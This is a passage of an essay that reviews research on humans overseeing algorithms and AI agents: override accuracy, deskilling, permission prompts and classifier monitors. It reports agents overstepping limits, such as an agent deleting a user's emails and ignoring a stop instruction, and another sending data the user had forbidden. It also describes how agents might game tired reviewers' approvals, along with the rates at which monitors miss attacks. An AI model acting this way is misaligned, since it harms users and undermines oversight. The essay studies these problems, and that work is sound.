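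If reducing the crew made flying less safe, the effect could be slow to appear in accident statistics. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, where about one flight in ten million has a fatal accident, these statistics can take up to six years to reveal the effect of a safety change.

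## What the supervisor knows and the machine does not

Besides seeing trouble early, a supervisor may know something that the machine would never detect, however long it ran. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

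The formula is sound, but broken legs are so rare that the data behind it probably contained none, and nobody could list every unusual event that might keep a man at home. A person can recognise such an event when it happens and work out what it implies. Meehl's case therefore justifies some overrides, even by someone who usually predicts worse than the formula.

Meehl did not think such cases were common. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, but the facts that tempt people to override a formula, such as a defendant's sincere manner, are often hard to verify and inconclusive.

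### Testing whether a person adds information

A supervisor can add information only if her judgement still helps to predict the outcome once we know everything the machine knew. If X stands for the machine's inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for her prediction, the condition is:

P(Y | X, Ŷ) ≠ P(Y | X).

Among cases in which the machine has identical inputs, the outcome must vary with the supervisor's prediction. A supervisor who predicts cinema visits badly in most weeks meets this condition if she always hears about injuries that the machine's inputs omit. A much more accurate supervisor does not meet it if her prediction depends only on the machine's inputs.

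*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turned the condition into a statistical test and tried it on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for a few characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make severe bleeding more likely.

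The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who have the same values on all nine of the score's inputs.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
4. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the doctors were telling apart patients who look identical to the score.

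A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need the hospital. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met both conditions, and the doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The chance of doing that well by luck is less than one in ten billion.

The doctors managed this even though their decisions were often less accurate than simple cut-offs on the score. In the table, patients "needed admission" if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

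| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors and lost what they knew. But the test is much better at detecting extra knowledge than at measuring its value, and the doctors' knowledge made a visible difference in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs. The score would also include some of that knowledge if the hospital added blood thinners to it.

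Supervisors intervene as well as predict, and an intervention can change the outcome, which complicates the test. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers who choose which students to help, and treats passing it as necessary for well-targeted help.

### Reading the same picture better

No two X-rays are identical, so this pairing doesn't work for images. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases that "look the same" to a set of algorithms, meaning that within the group none of the algorithms' predictions has much to do with the outcome. The paper compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, while the radiologists could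 partly tell who had one. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse but missed 16% of the collapses.

The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not, so the algorithms made 42 errors in this group. Following the three radiologists instead would have led to 41, 51 and 41 errors. So the radiologists had real information, but letting one of them overrule the algorithms would have prevented one error at best and added nine at worst.

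It would be better to treat their opinion as evidence. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the probability that there was none rose from 28% to 51%. Alur and colleagues accordingly fit a new prediction within each group, using the person's judgement as an input. They prove that its squared error satisfies

error with the person ≤ error of any algorithm in the set − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α,

where Cov(Y, Ŷ) is the covariance between the outcome and the person's judgement within the group, and α is the most that any of the algorithms' predictions still covaries with the outcome there. If the person's judgement is unrelated to the outcome, the method gives it no weight.

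The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information that the algorithms lacked. They were better at reading some of the X-rays, but a better algorithm could remove that advantage. The eight algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, so a newer one may already have done so. But no algorithm could work out from the inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score everything that a doctor learns by asking the patient.

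### How selective overrides have to be

Even a supervisor with useful knowledge can do harm by overriding too often. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and she reverses 60 of them. Each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so:

errors afterwards = machine's errors − right overrides + wrong overrides.

| Machine's errors | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors afterwards |
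|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 25 | 35 | 110 |
| 10 | 10 at most | 50 at least | 50 at least |

In the last row, the machine makes only ten mistakes. If the supervisor overrides it sixty times, at least fifty of those overrides replace correct decisions and do harm, even if she catches every mistake. The more accurate the machine is, the less often and more selectively she should override it.

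If all errors are equally harmful, the supervisor needs to be right more than half the time when she overrides the machine. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, she can achieve that by acting on a sign that is more than nine times as common among its errors as among its correct decisions. If it errs in 1% of cases, the sign has to be more than 99 times as common. A broken leg might meet that standard, but vague unease almost certainly would not.

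This standard, like the threshold for acting on an uncertain cue, is lower when letting an error through does more harm than a needless override. If it does 50 times as much harm, a sign only about twice as common when the machine is wrong as when it is right is enough to justify an override, even with the machine that errs in 1% of cases.

### Judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had to decide which defendants to release before trial while limiting how many would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but the judges could override it. They did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended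 detention.

A judge can reduce misconduct by detaining more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could extrapolate from the defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

They found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10%, or about six people, did better than the algorithm. These figures depend on the extrapolation, although other extrapolation methods gave similar results. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be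 anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they apparently differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had warned that people see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula.

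The algorithm was a simple points system. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included details of the charges and a pretrial officer's comments. The points system left out much of this information, but a current language model could read the whole report, so the best judges' advantage might be smaller today.

Making judges more accountable did not obviously help. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

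### Does the pair beat the better partner?

Bail is only one setting, and the algorithm used there was fairly crude. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI did better alone, this resembles comparing a supervised machine with an unsupervised one.

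On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, although they beat people alone by 0.64. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. In both, people saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

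| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely spot fake reviews had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. But the person and the AI were judging the same photograph or review, so the person had few chances to use relevant facts that the AI lacked. These tasks are therefore more useful for comparing how well people and AI interpret the same evidence than for measuring what a supervisor's outside knowledge can add.

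Most of these AI systems are now obsolete, but the losses seem to have persisted with newer ones. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the losses were fading. For their update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation.

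Some newer experiments are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. People might not add as much to a much stronger model.

People often reject good advice almost as readily as bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the sort a designer might pass to a person. With one form of help, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They were thus only 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one, far short of the ninefold difference a supervisor needs to improve on a machine that is right 90% of the time, if both kinds of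 mistake are equally harmful. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

One remedy is to collect the person's judgement before she sees the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles disagreements. It generally did better than giving people the AI's advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time and all their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time. If each person is right only 70% of the time, its accuracy falls to 86.8%, below that of the AI alone. Every disagreement takes two people's time, so the procedure suits diagnosis better than supervising an agent that acts every few seconds.

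Feedback might help people become more selective. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the data are also compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. But the result fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need prompt, clear feedback to develop sound intuition.

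### Odysseus and the missing fact

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people should sometimes give up the power to override an AI, because they mistake hard cases for easy ones and so follow its advice least when they would benefit from it most. Himmelreich says people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be unable to resist the Sirens. If they will not, he says, others may make the commitment for them.

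Suppose 100 cases look easy to a supervisor, so she decides them herself. Seventy really are easy, and both she and the AI would get them all right. The other 30 are hard, and she gets 15 of them right where the AI would have got 24. She gets nine fewer right than the AI would have. Telling her to defer when in doubt would not help, because she never feels unsure, but a commitment to defer made beforehand would.

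People also make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too much. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. One explanation, from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), is that somebody who would be slightly more accurate than the AI may still accept its answer because the improvement isn't worth the effort of checking. A commitment to defer does not help people who already defer too much.

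The best reply to Himmelreich is that binding supervisors to defer to the machine fails when the machine lacks the decisive fact. If Odysseus had been the only person aboard to see a rock ahead, the ropes would have kept him from steering around it. In a broken-leg case, a supervisor can be right to feel that the decision is easy, even though the machine has no way to get it right. In a similar case at a child-maltreatment hotline, a glitch caused a risk tool to show staff some wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. If their managers had bound them to defer, they would have had to act on the wrong scores.

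This reply refutes the rule of always deferring to the AI, but it doesn't show that people should override it whenever they feel sure. People can be as confident about an imaginary broken leg as about a real one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people weigh the AI's output together with their own evidence, so that it informs their judgement without replacing it. The proposal is sound in principle, but most of the bail judges presumably thought they were doing this.

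The supervisor could keep much of the benefit of both positions by making a narrower commitment, to override only when she can name a specific fact, confirm that the machine did not have it, and explain why it changes the answer. "He has broken his leg" would qualify, unlike "he doesn't look like a cinema-goer." An employer could also track results and give more freedom to people whose overrides turn out well, as those of about six of the 62 judges did. This requires knowing how the overridden cases would have ended otherwise, which the bail study showed is hard to find out. An urgent danger may leave no time to explain, so the rule should still let her pause the machine on suspicion.

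Meehl's observer could use her knowledge of the broken leg only by overruling the formula, which had no input for it. A supervisor can tell a language model about the leg and ask it to predict again. She still has to realise that the model lacks this information, which is part of the separate skill of predicting where it will fail. If the model is an agent that acts within seconds, she also has to provide the information before the model starts, as domain experts do when they direct coding agents.

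## What long supervision does to the supervisor

People learn to recognize trouble, and what a machine is likely to miss, mostly by doing the work themselves. Once a machine does the work, they get less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation therefore weakens the abilities it still requires of people.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is mainly about process plants. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. A once-experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when she has to act.

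The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this.

Automation can also hide the cues. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak and the controller keeps opening the inlet valve further to hold the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed that she had to keep opening it.

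Bainbridge saw that a computer's speed made monitoring even harder. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

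Her argument combines changes that happen at different speeds. Attention can fade within minutes, trust grows over days or weeks, and skills fade over months or years. A break may restore attention but not a lost skill.

### Attention within a session

In Norman Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Bainbridge cites his 1950 research to support the claim that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that alarms had to do the monitoring, which left the question of who would notice when an alarm failed.

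Pilots' minds also wander more when they have less to do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and, roughly every two minutes, asked what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without computer guidance.

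The evidence from partly automated cars is more mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The table shows the differences between Level 2 and manual driving, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change with automation on |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 (not significant) |
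| Looking away from the road | +0.51 |
| Side tasks, in simulators | +0.76 |
| Side tasks, on real roads | +0.11 (not significant) |

Studies of workload disagree partly because they measure it differently. In a study by Stapel and colleagues, experienced users rated their workload lower with the automation on, but drivers responded more slowly to a test signal. Researchers usually read slow responses as a sign of high workload, but drivers may also respond slowly because they have disengaged. Kim and colleagues found higher workload with automation, but tested only eight drivers.

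Findings on where drivers look also conflict. Gaspar and Carney found longer individual glances at the touchscreen but no increase in the average total time looking away from the road. In a 2022 simulator experiment by He and colleagues, drivers with automation looked longer at both a side task and the cues to upcoming traffic events. Automation frees some attention, and drivers may use part of it to watch for upcoming events.

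It is also unclear how quickly attention declines in a car. Miller and Boyle found that glances away from the road grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation but not without it. Three other studies found that reactions slowed more over time with automation, while two suggested the opposite. Mackworth's half-hour limit may apply better to a quiet control room than to a busy road.

Performance can also decline over a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 bowel examinations in Montreal, about half of them with AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. With AI, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day but in only 39.9% from the fourth onward. Without AI, the rate was about 40% throughout the day, so the AI's benefit had gone by the fourth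 procedure. Doctors may have responded less carefully to the alerts as the day went on, although the detection rates alone cannot show this.

### Trust over days and weeks

A supervisor can be right to check less as her trust grows. Suppose missing a failure is 50 times as bad for her as doing a check, so checking is worthwhile only if the machine fails more than 2% of the time. A standard rule for estimating the chance of failure after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). By that rule, her estimate falls to 2% after 48 clean runs, and she can reasonably stop checking.

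But a machine that really fails 4% of the time still has a 14% chance of completing its first 48 runs without a failure. About one supervisor in seven would then stop checking too early, and might not find out because she was no longer looking. Researchers call it complacency when people check a machine less than its reliability warrants.

The evidence that drivers become complacent comes mostly from comparing experienced users with new ones. Vasta and Biondi describe two studies in which only drivers who already had experience with partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. In a four-week trial with ten drivers, Reagan and colleagues found that automation increased phone handling in the second part but not the first. These studies are small, and people who already use such systems may differ from other drivers in ways besides experience.

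### Skill over months and years

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 airline pilots who were still flying, but with automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they ever practised flying after switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival this way, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assigned legs.

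The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument failures. In 47 of the 48 cases, the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to work out what. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots approached a stall, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. This test was hard because no instrument in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed.

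Foresight depends on the weaker skills. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of where the aircraft was and where it should be going was "flat-out intellectual work".

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), so paying attention to what the automation does may help preserve navigation skills. But the researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Mind-wandering may simply have caused errors on the day.

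### Doctors working without AI again

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some dates and not on others. The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points within about three months.

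Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI and found no significant loss of skill. The Polish study measured the share of examinations that found an adenoma or cancer, while the Norwegian study measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

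| Stage | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

A heavier workload could also have caused the drop in the Polish study, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of procedures rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI on, the doctors detected no more than they had before it was introduced. Either a busier clinic or a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for would produce this pattern.

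The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest declines, which could partly be regression to the mean. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it, which would be closer to complacency than to forgetting.

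The Norwegian trial does not rule out a decline in detecting the smallest polyps, which its measure ignored. But a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre over three years and also found that doctors maintained their detection rates without AI. Together, the three studies suggest that deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but far from established.

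### From cockpits to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and contains no new experiment.

The paper makes a good case that supervising agents is demanding and that current tools do little to help. It also cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. But much of its evidence of mental decline comes from other fields or from people using AI to write essays, and its evidence on agents is partly self-reported. The idea that months of supervising agents will erode a person's judgement is a reasonable inference, though the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that the decline is not inevitable.

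Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop in which developers train agents on tired supervisors' approvals. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones, while a tired reviewer approves 98% and 90%. The agent's overall approval rate goes up, but the gap between approval rates for sound and flawed plans, which training relies on, shrinks from 60 percentage points to eight. The agent might then learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than sound. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

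Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

### Do the remedies work?

Practice is the obvious remedy for fading skill, but the kind of practice matters. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. The 1971 experiment supports regular practice of thinking skills in particular. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, however, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults. The Polish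 doctors' detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI on some days.

Rotation is meant to counter fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and sharing long jobs among several supervisors. But each new supervisor has to catch up before taking over. If that takes 15 minutes for each half-hour turn, continuous cover requires the time of one and a half people, or two if it takes 30 minutes.

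An employer can check whether a supervisor is still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a supervisor reviews 100 a day. She will see a real error about once every ten working days, which is too rarely for anyone to tell whether she is getting worse. Five planted errors a day would provide 50 tests in that time. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not test this on people supervising agents. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors about the tests might avoid that problem, but the tests would still measure only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

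Supervisors also get regular practice at thinking ahead if they record their own predictions before seeing the machine's answer, as in the experiments where people and AI judged cases independently. But the extra work can outweigh the benefit. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so supervisors may also resist having to predict first.

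### People who never did the work by hand

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Casner and colleagues warn that pilots may not retain their flying skills as well if airlines cut back on initial training. Practice cannot maintain manual skills in someone who has only ever supervised a machine, because she never learned them.

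Working with AI does not seem to be enough to teach the skill. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial detected more polyps while the AI was on. After it was removed, their detection rate was still above its starting level, but Pedersen and colleagues found no improvement after adjusting for patient differences and other factors. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that last stage, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each doctor had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they were not complete beginners.

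Newcomers can still learn in other ways. Bainbridge thought that even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, although fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies and having operators practise solving problems with the information they have. Practising on recordings of a coding agent's runs might teach someone who has never written software to predict what the agent will do, but they would still need to learn to tell good code from bad.

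## Approving, watching and interrupting AI agents

A person who gives a coding agent a task sees a growing list of small actions, such as opening a file, changing a few lines or running a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median "turn", the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop, lasts around 45 seconds. An action may therefore come every few seconds.

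Before an agent acts, the supervisor may get a permission prompt to approve that one action. The agent waits for her answer, so she can take as long as she likes. During the run she can press a stop button, but this helps only if she notices the problem in time and the agent obeys. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. After the run, the supervisor can read the log, but by then it may be too late to undo the damage.

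If the machine's speed were the supervisor's only problem, permission prompts would solve it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

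Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The table shows how the testers and the classifier handled the 1,053 commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where they disagreed, and the other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
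| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have prevented very little extra harm, because the testers blocked only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

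Even that small gain would have drawbacks, because people also block safe commands and take time to answer. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. Cursor's figures give a rough idea of how often such a system interrupts people. It says its own classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

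The testers also got worse as sessions went on, much like Mackworth's clock-watchers. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of this drop may be because the testers who clicked through 50 prompts were less careful from the start.

The experiment is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, but it tested little of what human supervisors are supposed to be good at. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they knew little about the context and had nothing of their own to lose. In a real run, an agent about to delete a database might first fail to log in and then search for passwords, and a supervisor following those steps could become suspicious. The dangerous command in the experiment came without any such build-up, so the experiment measured reactive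 supervision rather than anticipation.

On the other hand, nobody needed to know the project to see that the command was dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Real users don't seem much stricter. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

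Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published while making auto mode the default. But modest flaws in the design could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

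### What a prompt leaves out

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where they knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. In one group, 34 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel, and had to approve or block each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

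They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and problems were frequent enough to keep people alert. The harm was also milder, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

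Sometimes nobody could spot the danger from the approval prompt alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file would see the problem.

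They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 people, 20 for each version. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
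| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Context clearly helped, although the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two versions could be due to chance. It also took time to read. Ten prompts at 33 seconds each would add five and a half minutes to a turn that the agent might otherwise finish in 45 seconds. A supervisor with several agents would soon fall behind on the checks.

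Many users avoid reviewing an agent's actions by switching off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

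Developers who check code carefully may not check actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so knowing about the risk does not seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

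### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude Code during May and June 2026. It took sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

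These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose auto mode and manual approval each had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24, and the systems flagged every harmful session. If they also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode, 24 of the 1,000 flagged sessions would involve serious harm, or 2.4%. If they flagged only 357 harmless sessions with manual approval, the share would be 24 of 381, or 6.3%. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe.

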